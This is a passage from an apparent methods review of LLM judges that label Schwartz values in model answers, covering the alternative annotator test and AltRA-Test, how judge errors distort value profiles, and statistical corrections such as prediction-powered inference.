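The margin *ε* allows the judge to do slightly worse than a human annotator because the judge is cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.2 for experts, whose labels cost the most.

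To allow for chance, the researcher runs a paired *t*-test. For each item, *d* is the person's point minus the judge's point, which is 1, 0 or −1. Then

*t* = (*d̄* − *ε*) / (*s* / √*n*),

where *d̄* is the average of *d*, *s* is its standard deviation and *n* is the number of items. Suppose that a person does better than the judge on 18 of 100 items, the judge does better on 12, and they tie on 70. The advantage probabilities are 0.82 for the judge and 0.88 for the person, so *d̄* is 0.06, and *s* is 0.55.

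| Margin | *t* | *p*-value | Does the judge beat the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (expert) | −2.6 | 0.006 | yes, before correction |
| 0.1 (crowdworker) | −0.7 | 0.23 | no |

The same 100 results can therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowdworker.

The researcher repeats the *t*-test for every annotator and must correct for the number of tests. The tests also depend on one another, because each annotator belongs to the comparison group for all the others. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid for dependent tests. With three annotators and a 5% limit on false alarms, it compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. The largest *p*-value within its limit counts as significant, along with any smaller ones.

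The judge's winning rate is the share of annotators it beats after this correction, and the judge passes the whole test if that rate is at least 0.5. Suppose the three *p*-values are 0.006, 0.03 and 0.20. Without the correction, the judge would beat two of the three annotators and pass. With it, only the first result remains significant, so the winning rate is 1/3 and the judge fails.

The test needs at least 30 items, and 50 to 100 are usually enough, although a margin of 0.1 can require up to 150. Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompting methods. These models are now old, so the results are mainly useful for showing how the test behaves.

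### Margins, weak annotators and rare values

The choice of margin can decide the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed with a margin above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05. Researchers should therefore fix the margin before they see the results. Allowing the largest margin against experts is also questionable, because their labels are usually the most reliable. A large margin may be acceptable for labelling thousands of a model's answers, but a smaller one makes more sense for a benchmark's reference labels, which affect the score of every judge later tested on the benchmark.

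A judge can also pass because the people are poor annotators. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a model beat all three people at labelling 58 components of a language model's internal activity. The people agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.29, while the model agreed with them at an average of 0.44. The model may well be the better annotator, but the result doesn't show that its labels are good. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting human agreement alongside the result, and using more items and a smaller margin when agreement is low.

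The choice of annotators to compare a judge with matters especially for values. On ValEval's original Schwartz items, crowdworkers matched 60% of the labels that graduates had chosen, and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 78%. That supports replacing those crowdworkers with the model, but not the graduates. Even a clear win over a small panel applies only to similar annotators. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that a judge beat all three annotators on sets of 74 and 72 questions, but all three were graduate students in natural language processing.

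A judge can also pass too easily when some labels are rare. In a dataset of summary ratings, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B passed on this property because it gave the top score about as often, although its ratings across the whole dataset correlated at only 0.12 with people's. Similarly, a judge that never reported humility would tie with every annotator on almost every sentence in *ValuesML*. To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

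Researchers should also run the test separately for each value. In a dataset that rates emotional support for queer young people on ten aspects, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four other aspects. With Schwartz's ten values and three annotators, separate tests require 30 comparisons. The correction then lowers the limit for the smallest *p*-value from 0.009 to about 0.0004, so researchers need more items.

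### The AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test works only if the same people label many of the same items. Crowdworkers often label a few items each, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, adapted the test to such data. Their group includes all three designers of the earlier test. The new version needs at least three human labels per item but no information about who gave them. It compares the agreement within a group of people with the agreement after the judge has taken one person's place:

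1. A program draws a bootstrap sample of items from the dataset.
2. For each item, it draws three human labels to form a panel.
3. It copies the panel and replaces one randomly chosen label with the judge's label.
4. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, for the human panels and for the mixed panels.
5. It subtracts the human alpha from the mixed alpha and adds a margin.
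6. It repeats these steps hundreds of times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

For panels of three, the margin is

*ε* = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).

Disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, can therefore rise by at most a tenth. For larger panels, the program multiplies the margin by 3 and divides it by the panel size, because replacing one label has less effect.

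The margin is small when people agree closely and larger when they don't. This suits tasks where some disagreement is legitimate, but it makes the test too lenient when people hardly agree. A panel of three people gives three pairs of labels, and only one pair is still fully human after a judge replaces one person. A judge that guesses at random, using each label as often as people do, therefore cuts alpha to about a third of its original value.

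| Human alpha | Lowest acceptable mixed alpha | Mixed alpha with a random judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In the last row, random guessing stays within the margin. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random judge never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. They therefore advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

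Few value benchmarks have the necessary labels. The Russian benchmark has only two human labels per text, and so does most of *ValuesML*. The argument dataset has three or more per argument and an alpha of 0.41, so it qualifies. The human check of *STONIC*, in which three people labelled 200 answers, also qualifies. Their kappa for the presence of a value was 0.415, so agreement in a mixed panel would have to stay above about 0.36. However, yes/no labels like these require more items. In the simulations with 200 items, judges more accurate than the people passed 82% of the time with two possible labels and at least 98% of the time with four or more.

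### Eighteen models on 20 datasets

Omar and colleagues applied the AltRA-Test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every kind of data, so they tested 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which told the model to reason step by step, 71 pairs passed (35%). When each model used its best prompt for each dataset, 95 passed (47%).

The second figure probably somewhat overestimates how often replacement is justified. The researchers chose the best prompt from up to five using results on the test items, so a prompt that passed by luck also counts. When they instead used a majority vote over three prompts for every model, the vote passed in 83 pairs (41%). Researchers who want to replace annotators should choose the prompt on separate items and run the test once.

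The results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments, the severity of hate speech or the intensity of loneliness. For loneliness, the human alpha was 0.90, and replacing one label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowered it to 0.57 under the default prompt. None of the datasets involves naming values. The closest contains moral judgements about real-life stories, and on that dataset Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45 while Llama 3.2 3B lowered it to 0.08. A model therefore needs to be tested on judging values specifically, even if it has passed on other tasks.

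About 100 items are often enough for the test. Models that passed with 300 items needed an average of 115 to pass. In the simulations, judges that were more accurate than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. A judge that fails with 100 items may therefore still be good enough, so it is reasonable to collect more labels.

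One dataset of photographs has independently known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the decisions directly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but the objects in photographs are much less open to interpretation than the values in a text. The test also cannot reveal mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators.

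The result also depends on which test is used. On the nine datasets that suited both tests, the AltRA-Test and the alternative annotator test gave the same decision for 68 of 94 pairs. On an irony dataset, nine models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the alternative annotator test. The AltRA-Test was better at separating good judges from bad ones in the simulations, but the irony dataset has no independently correct labels to show which test was right.

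### Value labels for social media posts

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly compared a value judge with individual people. They used GPT-4o to rate how strongly Twitter/X posts support each of the 19 refined Schwartz values, from 0 (no support) to 6 (strong support), so that users could choose which values to see more of. Posts that oppose a value and posts unrelated to it both get a 0, so the comparison can't show whether the model recognizes opposition.

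The researchers used about 4,500 posts from the study by Epstein and colleagues, each rated by at least four people. They measured how far each person's rating was from the average of the other people's ratings, and how far the model's rating was from the average of all the people's ratings.

| | Model | Individual people |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Root mean squared error | 1.45 | 1.74 |
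| Average error for caring | 1.31 | 1.62 |
| Average error for personal security | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives more weight to large errors. The model was closer to the consensus than people were on both measures, and there are too many posts for chance to explain the overall gap. But people were closer on average for personal security, achievement and stimulation. Replacing people with the model for all 19 values would therefore make the ratings for these three worse on this measure.

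The comparison also slightly favours the model, because the average of all the ratings is steadier than the average with one person left out and so a little easier to predict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues could remove this advantage by scoring the model against the same averages as each left-out person. The AltRA-Test would also suit these data, because it needs only three labels per post.

### Average readings and actual readers

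A judge gains a larger advantage when people disagree, because it is compared with an average that can fall between their ratings. Epstein and colleagues found that people disagreed about humility in a post about how not every disability is visible. If two people rate humility in such a post at 0, two rate it at 6 and a judge rates it at 3, the judge's error is zero because the average is 3, although none of the people chose 3. Each person is compared with the average of the other three ratings, which is 4 for someone who chose 0 and 2 for someone who chose 6, so each person has an error of 4.

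The alternative annotator test also rewards such a judge. Calderon and colleagues prove that the judge with the best possible result always gives the majority label, or the mean when the labels are ratings. With majority labels, an annotator who chose the majority label agrees with as many of the other annotators as the judge does, and one who chose a different label agrees with fewer, so the judge never does worse than the annotator it is compared with.

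For the social media ratings, the model's average error is 11% lower than people's, and its root mean squared error is 17% lower. The larger difference in root mean squared error could arise because the model avoided extreme ratings on disputed posts or because people gave careless extreme ratings. The figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

A researcher who needs one number per text, such as how much humility readers see in an answer on average, can reasonably use a judge that predicts the average well. But the average doesn't show that half of the readers in the example saw strong humility and half saw none. A researcher who wants to study those different readings needs a judge that predicts the distribution of labels or each person's response set (the labels that person would accept).

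Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also tested the model's ratings more directly with individual readers. They used the ratings to rank posts from 141 people's own feeds by a value important to each person. Participants saw the top 20 posts beside the top 20 in the platform's usual order, without being told which was which. They identified the feed with more of the value in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Recognition ranged from 47% for interpersonal conformity to 100% for concern for nature. The ratings therefore often matched something individual readers could see, although recognizing a value across 20 posts is easier than agreeing on its strength in one.

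### Testing each group separately

A judge can also pass by agreeing with the largest group of annotators. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different correct labels. A judge that labelled like the larger group often passed, while one that labelled like the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated.

One response is to reject judges that make the labels too uniform. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes a test that replaces an annotator with a model and checks whether agreement stays equivalent, so a judge can fail by raising agreement as well as by lowering it. Omar and colleagues offer a similar version of the AltRA-Test, but it needs many more items. A simulated judge exactly as accurate as the human annotators passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300. This version can detect that a judge hides variation, but not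 whose readings are missing.

The group-wise variant does show this, because the researcher runs the AltRA-Test separately for each group, drawing panels only from that group's labels. The researcher can then require the judge to pass in every group. Omar and colleagues tried this variant on safety ratings of chatbot conversations from 123 people, divided into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the labels were pooled: two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma passed in every group. The other three failed among the Latinx annotators, and Luna also failed in two other groups.

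These failures are only weak evidence for Omar and colleagues' interpretation that the models are misaligned with a particular group. All the failures were narrow, and failing a test doesn't prove that a judge is worse than a person. With 13 tests, even a good judge may narrowly fail one. Some of the passes also mean little, because human alpha was below the recommended 0.2 in several groups.

For values, the groups could be communities whose readings a benchmark should represent. Muslim and Western annotators could label the same arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha, and a judge would have to pass the test with both groups. Grouping people by their answers to a value questionnaire would show whether the judge's labels are closer to those of people who care about tradition or people who care about self-direction. Each group needs at least three labels per item, so testing a judge with four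 separate communities on 100 items takes at least 1,200 labels, and each label must cover every value under test.

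## What judge errors do to claims about a model's values

Researchers usually publish a value profile, which summarises how often or how strongly each value appears in a target model's answers, and compare it with other models' profiles. They rarely publish the judge's label for every answer. The profile includes the judge's errors, and a reader who sees only the profile can't tell how large those errors are.

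### From one label to a profile

Suppose a model writes that every child should be able to see a doctor. The best label is universalism, but a judge reads the answer as care for particular children and labels it benevolence. The model's profile then has one universalism answer too few and one benevolence answer too many. Over thousands of answers, these errors would largely cancel out if the judge made the opposite mistake equally often, but in the Russian benchmark, judges read universalism as benevolence about ten times as often as the reverse.

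Chetvergov and colleagues added up all such errors for the 20 models they tested as judges. They combined the ten values into Schwartz's four broader groups, with hedonism under openness to change, and compared the judges' totals with the totals from the reference labels.

| Group | Change in points | Share in judges' labels | Share in reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | +4.91 | 35.0% | 30.1% |
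| Conservation | −3.00 | 26.9% | 29.9% |
| Self-transcendence | −1.78 | 18.2% | 20.0% |
| Self-enhancement | −0.14 | 19.8% | 20.0% |

More than half of the errors (55.5%) moved a text from one group to another, affecting about 17% of all labels. The group totals changed much less because many of these errors cancelled out. The total for self-enhancement stayed almost the same because the judges added about as many texts to it as they removed. That balance depends on the benchmark having 100 texts for each value, and a real model's answers will have a different mix.

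The four groups also hide a larger distortion between universalism and benevolence. The judges gave universalism only 5.8% of their labels instead of 10%, while benevolence must have received about 12.4%. Anyone relying on these judges would report about twice as much benevolence as universalism in texts that contain equal amounts of both. Individual judges can be much worse. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, so universalism would almost disappear from a profile based on its labels. These figures come from short Russian texts and a prompt that did not define the values, so other judges and texts will produce different distortions.

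### Five judges, one set of answers

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov and colleagues show how much a model's value profile can change with the judge. They compared five judging procedures. Two first have a language model extract short statements from each answer. Three use DeBERTa, an encoder trained to detect whether a value is present.

| Procedure | Answers with any value | Answers with several values | Top three values across all models |
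|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama on extracted statements | 53.1% | 26.4% | benevolence, security, conformity |
| DeBERTa on extracted statements | 96.3% | 0.3% | universalism, security, conformity |
| DeBERTa on single sentences | 97.1% | 1.1% | security, conformity, benevolence |
| DeBERTa on whole answers | 97.1% | 12.6% | security, conformity, benevolence |
| FULCRA | 97.1% | 95.7% | benevolence, security, self-direction |

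The first two procedures score the same extracted statements, yet universalism ranked first with DeBERTa and second to last with ValueLlama. This is partly because DeBERTa scores only presence, while ValueLlama subtracts opposition from support. ValueLlama found universalism in just 4.5% of answers, though those answers nearly always supported it. It found self-direction in 28.5%, more than any other value, but support was much weaker on average, so self-direction ranked only fifth. A low average can therefore mean either that a value is rare or that the model's answers often oppose it.

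Claims about a single model's top value are especially unreliable. ValueLlama and FULCRA gave the same top value for only three of 34 model configurations, although their full rankings of the ten values agreed fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.71. FULCRA's two highest scores for an answer typically differed by 0.00024, so the top value it gives is close to arbitrary. The broader claim that security ranks near the top across models is more reliable, since all five procedures placed it among the top three values.

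### The check against three annotators

Chetvergov and colleagues compared three of the procedures with human labels for 200 of the answers, from nine models, to see which procedures match human readers. A value counted as present if at least two of the three annotators had found it. The annotators agreed only moderately.

| Procedure | Answers checked | Ranking score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULCRA | 91 | 0.893 | 0.806 |
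| DeBERTa on extracted statements | 200 | 0.784 | 0.629 |
| ValueLlama on extracted statements | 200 | 0.585 | 0.329 |

The ranking score is the probability that a procedure gives a higher score to a value people found than to one they didn't. Guessing would give 0.5, so ValueLlama did only slightly better than chance. Its F1 is also low. If people found about a third of the ten values in a typical answer, a judge that always reported all ten would have an F1 of 0.5.

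This is a problem for the study, because ValueLlama is its main judge and produces the free-answer profiles that the study compares with ratings and choices. The check may understate ValueLlama's ability, since it tests only whether a value is present, and ValueLlama's developers trained it to decide whether short statements support or oppose a value. FULCRA's lead is also uncertain, because the researchers had its output for fewer than half of the answers. FULCRA finds 3.5 values per answer on average and ValueLlama about one, while the annotators probably found three or four. Finding several values in almost every answer therefore helps FULCRA in this test, even though it makes FULCRA a poor guide to the most important value.

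### Why averages hide errors

Two judges can produce the same profile of a model's values while disagreeing about individual answers. If each judge finds security in 30 of 100 answers, but never in the same answer, both profiles show 30% for security even though the judges disagree on 60 answers.

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov and colleagues ranked 17 models by how consistent their values were across ratings, choices and free answers. The ranking barely changed when they replaced ValueLlama as the judge with each of the other procedures (correlations of 0.966 to 0.988). But half of the consistency formula measures whether a model's choices follow its own ratings, which requires no judge. That half is the same in every version, so it keeps the rankings similar even when the procedures disagree about the texts.

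A judge's labels can also agree with its own averages even if it ignores the text. Ye and colleagues report that 86.8% of ValueLlama's labels for models' statements matched the overall direction it had assigned to that model and value, and they treat this as evidence of stable measurement. A judge that answered "supports" 87% of the time, whatever the text, would match its overall direction just as often. Their test of whether value profiles predict safety is more informative. ValueLlama's profiles predicted which models were safer with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for questionnaires. However, the test included only 17 models, so that figure is imprecise, and a profile can predict safety even if its value labels are wrong.

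Averaging removes errors that are random and equally likely in both directions, but consistent errors, such as a preference for benevolence over universalism, remain however many answers the judge reads. Even an accurate average does not show which answers express a value. Researchers who want to know what kinds of question lead a model to appeal to security therefore need correct labels for individual answers.

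### The claims that *STONIC* withholds

Chetvergov and colleagues decided in advance what evidence each claim would need. For the claim that a model expresses the same values in its ratings and its free answers, they required usable value labels for at least 80% of the items in each of four collections of situations. None of the 35 configurations met this condition. ValueLlama found a value in at most 78% of any configuration's free answers.

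For all 18 configurations with enough data to calculate an effect, ratings and free answers had more similar profiles when they were about the same situation than when they were about different ones. The interval excluded zero for 14 of them. But the unlabelled answers may differ from the labelled ones. In a review of 40 examples, ValueLlama often returned nothing for answers that explicitly mentioned responsibility for the environment, which belongs under universalism. Leaving such answers out would bias the comparison.

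When ValueLlama labels a model's answers with security, the researchers also claim only that this judge found evidence of security in these texts, not that security is a trait of the model. They call their ranking of 17 models exploratory and warn against reading it as a ranking of alignment or moral quality, partly because it leaves out the other 18 configurations.

### How two recent studies checked their judges

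Many studies use one judge and report one figure for its agreement with people. Rakshit and colleagues built ValueJudge, in which GPT-4.1-mini finds the values in a text and GPT-4.1 decides their direction. Its kappa with human labels was about 0.62. The paper's main text bases this figure on 240 examples, while the appendix describes 160 texts that two people labelled together. The researchers revised the value definitions after comparing the judge's labels with people's. If they reused any of those texts in the final test, the kappa is too high.

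In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) adapted models' advice to individual users' values. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each answer expressed each of the 19 refined values on a scale from 1 to 6. As a check, 51 people gave 3,060 ratings of 510 answers, and the correlation between their ratings and the judge's was 0.48.

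These two figures can't show which judge is better. ValueJudge had to match categories that two people had agreed on, while the other judge had to match ratings by single readers, who disagree among themselves. If half of the variation in single ratings were noise, a judge that correlated at 0.48 with those ratings would correlate at about 0.68 with the readers' shared view. But half of the ratings concerned values that had been chosen as irrelevant to the situation. Including them raises the correlation, because telling relevant from irrelevant values is easier than judging the strength of relevant ones.

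ValueJudge's kappa is high enough to support claims about broad patterns in advice like the sampled texts, but it gives less support to claims about small differences between kinds of text. A main finding of Rakshit and colleagues is that GPT-4o's advice matched its stated values less well when the model reasoned first, with a score of 0.422 instead of 0.451. That gap could be real, or the judge could have missed more values in one kind of answer. Separate kappas for answers with and without reasoning would help settle the question.

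Missed values matter even more for the claim that models "suppress" values, meaning that a value appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. ValueJudge's prompt tells it to leave out doubtful values. If it missed 20% of the values in final answers, a fifth of the values it found in the reasoning would count as suppressed, even if all of them also appeared in the answer.

Rakshit and colleagues also used ValueJudge both to decide which rewritten answers to keep and to score the result. The best version raised GPT-4o's score from 0.451 to 0.577, but this procedure favours any rewrite that the judge misreads in the desired direction. The researchers acknowledged the problem and ran a blind comparison, in which people preferred this version's answers to the originals 65% of the time, excluding ties. That supports the claim that the answers improved but doesn't confirm by how much.

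Poole and Jahanbakhsh support one of their claims with direct human ratings, so it doesn't depend on the judge. When the prompt named the two values most relevant to a user, people rated those values 0.19 points higher, while their ratings of other values hardly changed. But the largest gains in the paper come from fine-tuned models, and the judge's accuracy on those models' answers is untested because people did not rate the answers for values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they left these answers out of the human check because fine-tuning changes style, which could influence the ratings. They expect the judge to agree with people at least as well on these answers, because the values in them are stronger.

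### Correcting a count

Researchers can correct a profile if they know how often the judge makes each kind of error. Two rates are enough for one value. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of answers with the value in which the judge finds it. Specificity is the share of answers without the value that the judge correctly leaves unlabelled. If the true share of answers with the value is *p*, the judge will report

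observed share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.8, a specificity of 0.9 and an observed share of 31%, the true share is (0.31 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.7 = 30%. The correction is small only because the errors nearly cancel at this frequency. In 1,000 answers, the judge misses 60 of the 300 that express the value and wrongly reports it in 70 of the others. The same judge is much further off for rarer and more common values:

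| True share | Observed share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 60% | 52% |

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a sample that people have labelled, so they are uncertain too. If the sample has 100 answers without the value, an estimated specificity of 0.9 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.84 to 0.96. Over that range, the corrected share runs from 23% to 36%, even if the sensitivity is exactly right.

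### When the judge errs differently on two models

The correction can make a comparison worse if researchers measure the judge's errors on one model and use them to correct the results for another. Suppose models A and B both express security as a value in 30% of their answers. Model A names dangers openly, while model B only hints at them, so the judge misses more of B's security answers and wrongly labels fewer of B's other answers as security.

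| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Observed share | 31% | 21.5% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 30% | 16% |

The judge's labels show a gap of 9.5 points where none exists, and the correction widens it to about 14. Labelling more of model A's answers would not help, because researchers need a labelled sample from each model they compare. Error rates from a public benchmark cannot replace these samples, since the benchmark's texts may be easier or harder to judge than either model's answers. The 200 labelled answers in *STONIC* come from nine models, or about 22 per model, which is too few to correct each profile separately.

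Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses such a sample more directly. The judge labels all of a model's answers, and people label a random sample of them. The estimate is

judge's share in all answers + (people's share in the sample − judge's share in the sample).

Suppose the judge finds security in 31% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 400, it finds security in 132 answers (33%) and people find it in 126 (31.5%). The corrected estimate for the full set is 31% + (31.5% − 33%) = 29.5%. This is lower than the people's 31.5% because the judge found security more often in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more of it.

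The precision of the estimate depends on how often the judge and the human labellers disagree. If they disagree on 52 of the 400 answers, the 95% interval extends about 3.7 points either way, compared with 4.6 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 200 more of them. If they disagree on only 20 answers, the interval extends about 2.4 points either way. A poor judge saves little labelling, but it doesn't bias the estimate as long as the sample is random and comes from the same model.

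Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If annotators read too much security into a model's answers, the corrected profile will contain their error instead of the judge's. For texts with several reasonable readings, the result estimates what these annotators would have said about all the answers.

### Values in a text and values of the people who agree with it

*Value Portrait* raises a more basic objection, that the values annotators and judges perceive in a text may reflect stereotypes about what people with certain values say. This objection would apply even to a judge that matched annotators perfectly. *Value Portrait* argues that an item should count as a measure of tradition, for example, only if people who care about tradition find it closer to their own thoughts than others do.

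To test existing labels, the researchers showed people texts from two datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA, and asked how similar each text was to their own thoughts. They then compared the ratings with the same people's answers to a value questionnaire. Only 5% of the ValueNet texts and 10% of the FULCRA texts had ratings with the expected link to the labeled value. They also asked GPT-4o to write replies expressing particular values, and only 11.25% of these had the intended link.

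The low figures don't show that the labels are wrong. Advice to visit a sick friend clearly expresses benevolence, but nearly everyone agrees with it, so agreement can't distinguish the people who care most about benevolence. The test can also miss real links. The paper's main study averaged 46 raters per item, and with that many, a true correlation of 0.3 would fail to reach significance about half the time. Chance also produces false links. *Value Portrait* tested 520 replies against ten values and kept 549 links, but about 220 would have passed the same threshold if no reply had any real connection to the raters' values.

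Chetvergov and colleagues reply in *STONIC* that one method measures the values a text expresses and the other measures the values of the people who agree with it. This answers the objection if a researcher claims only that a model's answers express benevolence, but not if the researcher also claims that the model prioritises benevolence as a benevolent person would. *Value Portrait* comes closer to testing the second claim, because it measures whether the model agrees with the same replies as benevolent people do. But a model might agree with those replies for reasons unrelated to benevolence, such as their polite tone.
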